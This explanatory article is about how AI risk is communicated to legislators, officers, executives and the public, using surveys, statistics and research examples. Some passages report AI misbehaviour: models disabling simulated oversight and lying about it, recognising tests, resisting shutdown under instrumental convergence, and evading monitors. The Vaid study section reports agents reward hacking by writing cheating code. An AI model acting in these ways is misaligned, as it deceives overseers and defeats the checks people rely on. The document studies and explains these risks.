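# Communicating AI risk to policymakers, the military, business leaders and the public

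## What has to be communicated, and to whom

Communicating AI risk means explaining the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to people who do not work on it. Much of this work is done by AI safety researchers, who study and develop ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Campaigners, company executives, officials and journalists also contribute. The subject reached a wide public in May 2023, when many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Legislators, military officers and company directors now have to judge such claims, usually without training in computer science.

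### The claims

AI safety researchers make four main claims. People often run them together, although the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, is the least disputed risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments commissioned and more than 100 experts guided, documents people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminal and state-linked hackers using it in their operations. Biological weapons are the gravest case. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

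Accidents are harms that nobody wanted. Most are mundane, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or writing faulty software. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because people have less chance to step in before the damage happens. Some accidents start in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. Its training had rewarded both reaching the coin and reaching that place, and the researchers could not tell which it had learned until they moved the coin.

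Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The argument that this could happen starts with developers building systems that can plan and act for long stretches. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that differ from the intended ones, as in the coin example. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so a capable system would tend to resist shutdown. Researchers call this tendency for systems with different goals to share sub-goals "instrumental convergence". If the system can also hide its actions and get around security measures, people may fail to stop it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human experts at nearly all mental tasks.

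Extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people, is the most extreme risk in that argument. Misuse could also cause extinction, for example through an engineered pathogen. Many writers instead use "existential risk", a broader term that also covers permanent loss of human control over the future.

### What people have observed and what they forecast

Some risks from misuse and accidents already show up in real events. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident data through August 2026, lists crime, false information and failures in critical systems among them. It is harder to say how common these events are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic data on the prevalence and severity of scams, blackmail and similar crimes as still limited.

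The observed evidence for loss of control is fragmentary and comes mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens the tests as evidence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The report still judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025, and the systems have advanced since.

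Everything beyond those fragments is forecast, and experts disagree about it. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or a comparably bad outcome; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and published its latest catastrophe forecasts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

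| Who answered | What they put a number on | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, no date set | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities causing, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in damage, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Standing expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% |
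| The same panel, if progress is rapid | The same catastrophe | Median 10% |

These figures measure different things. It would be a bad mistake to give 21.5% as the chance that AI kills everyone, because a very expensive cyberattack with no deaths would count toward that figure. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. In the 2023 survey, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, so neither figure alone represents the responses well.

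Asking a chatbot will not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. A legislator's aide who asked a chatbot would conclude that the experts more or less agree.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI training and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off. The other expects advanced systems to behave as agents, with drives toward self-preservation. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The least worried respondents tended to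 know the least about AI safety concepts, and 63% of the sample knew at most the name of instrumental convergence. Field concludes that the concepts should be taught first. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and only about one in ten of those invited responded.

### Four audiences

Saeri and colleagues base a group's responsibility for a risk on its ability to reduce the risk, its obligation to do so, and whether the harm happens if it does nothing. Their panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most exposed to AI risks, and put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The most exposed people are therefore mostly not the ones who can act directly, and a message that suits one group may contain nothing another can act on.

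Policymakers, meaning legislators, ministers, regulators and their staff, can pass laws, pay for independent testing and compel companies to disclose what they know. They answer to voters, or to whoever appointed them, for the consequences of both acting and waiting. The international report calls their position an "evidence dilemma" because rules made early may entrench ineffective measures, while proof may arrive only after the harm has happened. Few can specialise in AI. A legislator also has to deal with issues such as farm bills and hospital closures, and leaves much of the reading to staff.

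Military officers and defence officials choose which AI systems the armed forces buy, how to test them, and which decisions stay with a person. They also have to consider what a rival's forces will do with the same technology. A commander answers for the mission, the lives of subordinates and compliance with the laws of war, and some of that responsibility is personal in a way that a legislator's responsibility for a vote is not. Procurement takes years, while an operational decision may take minutes, and officers change posts often enough that whoever heard last year's briefing may be gone. Saeri's panel named national security, finance and information as the three most vulnerable sectors.

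A handful of business leaders run the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The rest run companies that buy AI. A hospital or bank executive has no say over how a model is trained, but does decide whether an AI agent may move money, open patient files or run code without approval, and those permissions largely determine how much damage a failure can do. Executives answer to boards and owners, and to courts and regulators when something goes wrong. Boards have many other matters to discuss, so AI safety may get only one agenda item.

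The public has no duty to know anything about AI and gives it whatever attention is left after work and family. One person who votes, complains, or stops using a product has little effect, but large numbers of people doing so put pressure on the other three audiences. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that public approval and trust affect what policymakers put first, and that about half the country has no college degree.

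### Who is speaking

An audience judges both a claim and the person or organization making it. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports a founding experiment in which people read articles from sources of high or low credibility. Readers moved further toward an article's position when they thought its source was credible. Four weeks later, arguments from the less credible sources had changed just as many minds, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this delayed gain for less credible sources.

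The evidence for the immediate effect of a credible source is stronger. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which found that credible sources were more persuasive by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations just after people received the message. This means the average person who heard from the credible source was more persuaded than roughly 65% of those who heard from the less credible one, a useful advantage but not enough to make up for a bad argument.

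*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* recounts that Carl Hovland's group at Yale defined source credibility in the 1950s as expertness plus trustworthiness. Expertness is the messenger's ability to know the truth, and trustworthiness is whether the audience thinks the messenger will tell it or slant it for gain. A messenger can have one without the other. For example, *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes focus groups in which some people treated drug companies as the official source on their products, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they considered them impartial.

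AI companies are in much the same position as the drug companies. Most of the people who have worked with unreleased models and read the internal test results are paid by the company that made them, and they often hold shares in it. Their reassurances sound like marketing, and their warnings can too, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. University researchers and independent critics have grants and reputations to protect, but less money at stake. However, they may lack access to what they criticise, and the international report notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Former employees seem to have both the inside knowledge and the independence that make a speaker credible, which is part of why company insiders drew such attention in September 2026, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

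A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A speaker can present that result to a hospital director as a threat to patient records, or to a military officer as a capability that a rival will also have. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast, then chooses a candidate based on food prices, has a real concern about AI, but one with low salience.

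### How far apart experts and the public are

The standard comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based experts between August and October. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| Share who… | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
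| feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| are highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| have little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ widely on whether AI will be good for people, but only slightly on whether companies deserve confidence. Experts also differ among themselves. In Pew's expert sample, 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those who work in business. Pew could not weight the expert sample, so its overall results depend on who replied.

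*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's later survey, which covers only the public. In February 2026, 40% of the 5,119 adults surveyed expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively, while 63% said it was advancing too quickly. More contact with AI has not obviously improved people's opinion of it. Half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and adults under 30 are the most likely to expect harm to society.

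In a newer survey, however, experts were more pessimistic than the public about the chance of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%. The two results are compatible, because an expert can expect AI to do the country good on balance and still expect at least one disaster. The groups also have different levels of AI capability in mind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on earlier rounds of the same panel and finds that where the public and the experts disagree about future capabilities, the public expects slower progress 71% of the time.

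Pew's numbers therefore don't show that the public is already persuaded of what AI safety researchers say. Yam told Wiblin that some respondents did mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The answer that stayed with both Yam and Wiblin came from a schoolteacher who feared that children would stop developing their own curiosity and critical thinking.

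## What legislators understand of probability and of AI

Claims about AI risk often reach legislators as numbers, such as a forecast of catastrophe or the error rate of a safety test. Interpreting them takes statistical literacy, the ability to understand and use probabilities, averages and test results. The Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, has twice had pollsters test the statistical literacy of members of Parliament.

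### The tests of British MPs

In late 2011, interviewers asked 97 MPs in person for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. The answer is 25%, because each spin has a 50% chance of heads and one spin does not affect the other. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, only 40% of the MPs got it right, and 45% said 50%.

The interviewers also asked the MPs whether they felt confident with numbers. BBC News' *What happened when MPs took a maths exam* reports that similar shares of Conservative (76%) and Labour (72%) members said they did, but 77% of Labour members got the coin question wrong, compared with 47% of Conservatives. MPs' confidence with numbers therefore seems to be a poor measure of their ability.

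The society commissioned a second survey, which 101 MPs answered online between November 2021 and January 2022. It repeated the coin question and added two more. For one, MPs had to give the mean and the mode of the dice rolls 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6. The mean is 3, and the mode, the most common value, is 1. The other question concerned a virus test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, meaning that one in every 1,000 people without the virus tests positive. If you test positive, what is the probability that you have the virus? The right answer is that there is not enough information to know. In December 2021 another pollster put the same questions to 2,001 UK adults.

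| Share who answered correctly | MPs, 2011 | MPs, 2021–22 | UK adults, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two heads from two tosses | 40% | 52% | 25% |
| Mean of five dice rolls | not asked | 64% | about 25% |
| Mode of five dice rolls | not asked | 63% | about 25% |
| Virus test | not asked | 16% | 15% |

MPs did better than voters on the questions about coins and averages, by at least two to one. On the virus test question, they did no better than voters, and neither group did better than someone guessing at random. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, because the question had six possible responses, including "Don't know".

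The samples of MPs are small. Anthony Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, puts the plausible range for the 2021–22 coin result at 41% to 61%, and the change since 2011 at between a one-point fall and a 24-point rise. In a companion article, he calculates a much narrower range for the public sample, 23% to 27%. Masters thinks a real improvement among MPs is likely. The switch from interviews to an online form may also have raised the score, since an MP at a computer can look something up or ask an aide. The 2024 general election has since replaced many of the MPs who took part, and a few short questions are a limited measure of statistical literacy.

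### What a positive result means

The virus question matters most for AI. To answer it, you need to know how common the virus is and what share of infected people the test misses, as well as the false-positive rate.

Suppose the test misses nobody, and a million people take it. If one in 10,000 has the virus, 100 people are infected, and all of them test positive. Of the other 999,900, one in 1,000 also tests positive, which makes about 1,000 false positives. Only 100 of the roughly 1,100 people who test positive are infected, so the chance that a person with a positive result has the virus is about 9%. If one in 100 has the virus instead, the same test gives 10,000 true positives and 990 false ones, and the chance rises to about 91%.

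The same calculation applies to alarms for AI misbehaviour. Imagine a company whose AI agents carry out a million tasks a day. A program monitors what the agents do and raises an alarm when it detects misbehaviour, such as deleting files without permission. It catches every real case but also raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless tasks.

| How often agents misbehave | Real cases a day | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is right |
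| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 task in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |

A legislator who hears that the monitor wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless tasks may conclude that an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. In the top row, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The monitor is still useful, because it has narrowed a million tasks to 1,100 that somebody should look at. But if a law required a person to review every alarm, at ten minutes each, the company would need about 183 hours of staff time a day. A second monitor could cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Two copies of the same monitor would probably fail on the same tasks.

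Testing AI is harder than testing for the virus in some ways. Health officials can estimate how common an infection is by testing a random sample of people with a more accurate test. Estimating how often AI agents misbehave is much harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A capable AI system might also learn what sets off the monitor, which a virus can't do. If the monitor missed half the real cases in the top row, an alarm would be right only about 5% of the time, and 50 cases a day would pass without an alarm.

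### How politicians weigh evidence

Sums like these have a right answer, but most political decisions also require judgement. Several groups of researchers have tested how politicians and officials use it.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with those of people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They were more inclined to keep backing a failing course because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take a risk also depended heavily on how the researchers described the choice.

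In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied the mid-level officials who often brief the people at the top. They ran their experiment at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and at the banks' workshops, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees completed it. Participants said what effect they expected a development programme to have and how sure they were. They then saw study results and answered again.

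The benchmark was Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. Variance measures uncertainty, so an imprecise study should change a belief less than a precise one. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points and a study finds 5. If the belief and the study result have the same variance, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study result's variance is three times as large, k is one quarter and the new estimate should be 3.5.

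The participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, and to give a range of plausible effects 31% too narrow. The researchers at the workshops showed much the same biases as the officials, which suggests that a course in statistics may not cure them. Changing how results were presented did help. People paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies.

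The experiment used evidence about development programmes, where good news means that a programme works. It did not test whether officials would lean the same way when the evidence concerns a danger.

Politicians may also misread a number because they dislike what it implies. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are very reluctant to change their beliefs and that they reason in ways that justify their initial choices. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it was strong in an experiment with 954 Danish city councillors. Some councillors compared parents' satisfaction with two schools using raw counts, from which they had to work out the rates, 84% at one school and 75% at the other. When the schools were called A and B, roughly three quarters picked the better one. Others saw one school labelled public and the other private,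 a contested issue in Danish politics. In these groups, and in a parallel test about road maintenance, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures favoured the side they strongly preferred, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures went against it.

In a further test, giving councillors five sets of figures instead of one widened the gap between those who liked the correct answer and those who did not, mainly because the first group got better at finding it. Danish citizens showed a broadly similar bias. The councillors could evidently do the arithmetic, since most got it right when they had no stake in the answer.

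### What legislators know about AI

Surveys of legislators mostly ask for their opinions of AI. It is hard to find one that tests their knowledge of it, as the coin question does for probability, but some ask how much they think they know. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of 108 British MPs felt optimistic about AI in May 2023, while 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The 2011 test showed that self-ratings are weak evidence, although here at least the MPs were admitting to a gap in their understanding.

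Advocates who meet legislators give more specific examples. Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. García Martínez also quotes an advocate in Washington, writing as Mass_Driver, who says that at least five congressional offices were surprised in December 2024 to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply look at a large language model and see how it reaches its answers. A district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

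These stories are plausible, but they come from people arguing for more advocacy, who have reason to remember the offices that knew least. They also date from before AI became a major issue in Congress. By April 2026, members at a House subcommittee roundtable were raising specific worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that one member feared federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about laws against fake pornography of real people, and a third worried that an AI system might block a military strike on moral grounds.

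Legislators also use AI themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of Congress and their staff now use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, and that both chambers have approved several chatbots for official work. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 40 state legislators. Most used AI in their legislative work, yet 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans, who tended to prefer regulation by the states. These percentages are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. If that was the split, one Democrat changing sides would move the party's figure by about seven points.

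### Who advises them

Legislators don't need to understand a monitoring system themselves if someone who works for the legislature does. The US Congress used to have a dedicated body for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*, an undated article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that committee staff had fallen by 33% since 1994 and staff at support agencies by 39%.

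Some of the gap has closed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and projected 175 for 2025, including 41 PhDs. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, but it covers everything from gene editing to space travel, so only some of its staff work on AI. GAO also runs expert talks in a House office building. By March 2025, staff from 59 of the more than 500 members' offices in Congress had attended.

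The Congressional Research Service, which writes bill summaries and prepares briefings on request, is still hiring staff to cover AI. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that $1.6 million would help pay for AI-focused staff and a specialised, confidential model. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the service had tried to clear a backlog by having AI write bill summaries, but less than 3% of them met its standards. This failure rate matters because many congressional offices already use chatbots for summaries.

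Outside organisations fill part of the gap with fellowships and training. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, on the staffers who now come asking for help because "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The foundation runs a fellowship that trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior people, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These programmes bring knowledge into an office quickly, but some of the teachers have an interest in the outcome, and a staffer new to the subject may have trouble telling the technical lesson from the policy view.

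The UK Parliament has kept its own research office, though a small one. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026) puts its permanent staff at 13, eight of whom do research on subjects ranging from health to energy. PhD students on 13-week placements do much of the drafting. The office can produce about 30 major briefings a year, each of at most 3,600 words plus a summary, and each usually takes three to six months. Drafts draw on interviews with academics, companies, campaigners and officials, and a cross-party board advises on topics. Bennett, who runs the office, argues that parliamentarians trust its work because it serves only them, and cites a research review in which legislators were more likely to use evidence from a provider they knew. AI systems can change considerably in the six months a briefing may take. The office also writes shorter rapid responses,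 but it has few people to write them.

Legislators split by party on whether to build more government expertise in AI, at least in American states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. Only 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact gap is uncertain.

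### Is ignorance the obstacle?

Most scholars of science communication think the deficit model, which blames public mistrust or indifference on a lack of knowledge, is wrong. Applied to AI, the model implies that legislators and voters would change their minds if somebody explained the technology to them properly. Field's advice to teach AI safety concepts first comes close to this view.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, apply the criticism to AI. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and compared some of the answers with earlier surveys of the UK public. Both groups picked the same top three harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. That would be surprising if public worry came from ignorance. The groups disagreed about the benefits, as fewer than 1% of researchers thought that AI could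 have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

The survey also gives little support to the idea that knowing more about AI makes people fear extinction. Asked in an open question what worried them most, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The rest may also worry about existential risk, since each person was naming only a top concern. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and they answered before the past two years of progress. Even so, people who know a great deal about AI clearly don't all worry most about the same thing.

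In the survey of legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The two parties largely agreed about the problem but differed over how much government should do about it, and a better explanation of neural networks is unlikely to change that disagreement. The Danish experiment suggests that extra evidence may even push people further apart on such a question.

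But missing knowledge is sometimes the obstacle. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited mayors from a random subset of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. In a separate experiment on early-childhood programmes, mayors and other officials gave more weight to larger studies and showed little sign of motivated reasoning, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

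Unlike sending reminder letters, regulating AI companies is expensive, difficult and politically contested, so a 45-minute talk is unlikely to influence it as much. Policymakers may also weigh local advice against the evidence. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc found that policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on school enrolment was 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it.

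Some choices about AI resemble the Brazilian case because they depend on a fact or a number that a legislator has wrong. An office that believes whistleblower laws already protect AI developers' staff will see no reason to back a bill that protects them. Another bill might order a company to shut down an AI system whenever its monitor raises an alarm. Two legislators who want the same level of safety and trust the same experts might still vote differently on it, because one thinks an alarm is right 99.9% of the time and the other has worked out that the figure may be 9%. Ten minutes with the table of alarms could change the first legislator's vote. It would do much less to sway a legislator who opposes the bill because they think Washington has no business running a software company.

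## Putting a technical finding into words and numbers an outsider can use

The table of alarms is useful to a legislator because it converts an error rate into a number of false alarms a day. Research papers usually leave that conversion to the reader. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports one main result as "OR = 119, 95% CI [72.0, 197]". To make this usable, someone has to explain in ordinary words what the finding is, how the researcher got it, how certain it is, and which decision it is relevant to.

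### From the paper to a plain sentence

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code, where an automatic check labelled passing code "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code with that label, 94% cheated.

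The technical name for this behaviour is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. "Cheating" is clearer, though it suggests a motive that nobody measured. The most common naming error is to claim more than the study found, as in "AI agents go rogue together". Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, object to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from a company to its product. In Vaid's experiments, too, a person decided what the automatic check would accept.

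Outsiders are less likely to misread the two cheating rates, 7% and 94%, than the odds ratio (OR) of 119. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 119 doesn't mean "119 times as likely to cheat", which would be impossible because a rate of 7% can only rise about 14-fold before it reaches 100%.

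A speaker who leaves out how the researcher got the result turns a laboratory rate into a claim about the world. For example, "94% of AI agents cheat" is false. All the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could fully pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. All this won't fit into a briefing, so a sensible rule is to keep the limitation most likely to change the listener's decision.

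The gap between 7% and 94% is far too large to be due to chance, and similar gaps appeared in several other models. But the study gives no figure for how often agents cheat in companies' own systems. Speakers commonly make the mistake of being as confident about that rate as they are about the experiment's results.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how doubt about each part of an argument reduces confidence in the whole. Its example is a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent, a company that is 95% confident in each can be only about 70% confident in the whole fragment (0.95⁷). To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, it would need 99.3% confidence in each part.

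The same calculation applies to a warning. Suppose a speaker argues from Vaid's study that a hospital's AI agents are at risk. The argument depends on four claims: the hospital's model behaves like the one in the study, the effect also occurs in hospital work, a first act of cheating happens, and staff miss it. A speaker who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% sure that all four are true.

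The last step is to say what the listener might do differently. Vaid suggests that systems label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. A speaker can also reasonably conclude that companies should test agents in groups as well as individually. The study does not show whether a law should require this, let alone whether governments should pause AI development. Speakers often attach the policy they already favoured. Others stop at "this is concerning" and leave the listener with nothing to decide.

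### What "above 10% within a decade" means

When a scientist puts the chance of AI causing human extinction "above 10% within a decade", the number expresses a degree of belief, unlike Vaid's count of agents. The scientist thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten balls. Forecasters who make hundreds of predictions can check numbers like this, because about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely should happen. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, although a forecaster's record on smaller questions is some evidence of skill.

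A scientist who says the risk of extinction over the next decade is "above 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1.05% a year, but someone who expects superintelligence in the eighth year would put nearly all the risk after that. The listener also needs to know what the scientist assumes about future safety measures, and whether "extinction" includes a permanent loss of human control.

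Two experts who both say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone may disagree about why. Suppose the first thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives this decade and that it would certainly kill everyone. The second is sure it will arrive this decade and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. News that superintelligence is a year away would push the first expert's estimate close to 100% and leave the second's unchanged. An average can hide even larger disagreements. If half of a panel says 1% and half says 19%, the average is 10%, though no one on the panel gave that estimate.

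Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the premises behind such disagreements. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises, and to label each one as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. The table covers existential risk and counts only disagreements that did not follow from another disagreement.

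| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts about the present | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Guests argued about causes and forecasts far more than would be expected from the share of premises on those subjects, and less about facts or values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. A legislator who hears two experts give very different probabilities would learn more by asking each of them those two questions than by averaging the numbers.

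Forecasts alone made up 48% of the disagreements about jobs. In the debate about AI companions, definitions and values seemed to matter more, but the sample was too small to be sure. The guests of one podcast don't represent experts as a whole, and the language models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. But two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

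### Percentages, frequencies and words

Percentages are compact and easy to compare, but people often have to guess what the percentage is of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. The standard meaning is that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose it. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow. Similarly, a listener could take "a 10% extinction risk" to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

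Natural frequencies count cases, as in "94 of every 100 agents". They help most with problems like the virus test that most MPs got wrong, but they don't help everyone. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled many experiments and found that about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with percentages.

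Frequencies can also make a risk seem larger than percentages do. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The likely reason is that "20 of every 100" makes people picture violent patients.

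Stating the risk of extinction as a frequency, such as "1 in 10", has an extra problem. People may ask "1 in 10 of what?", since there is only one world. Comparing the risk to drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten is less misleading, because people are unlikely to mistake it for a record of past events.

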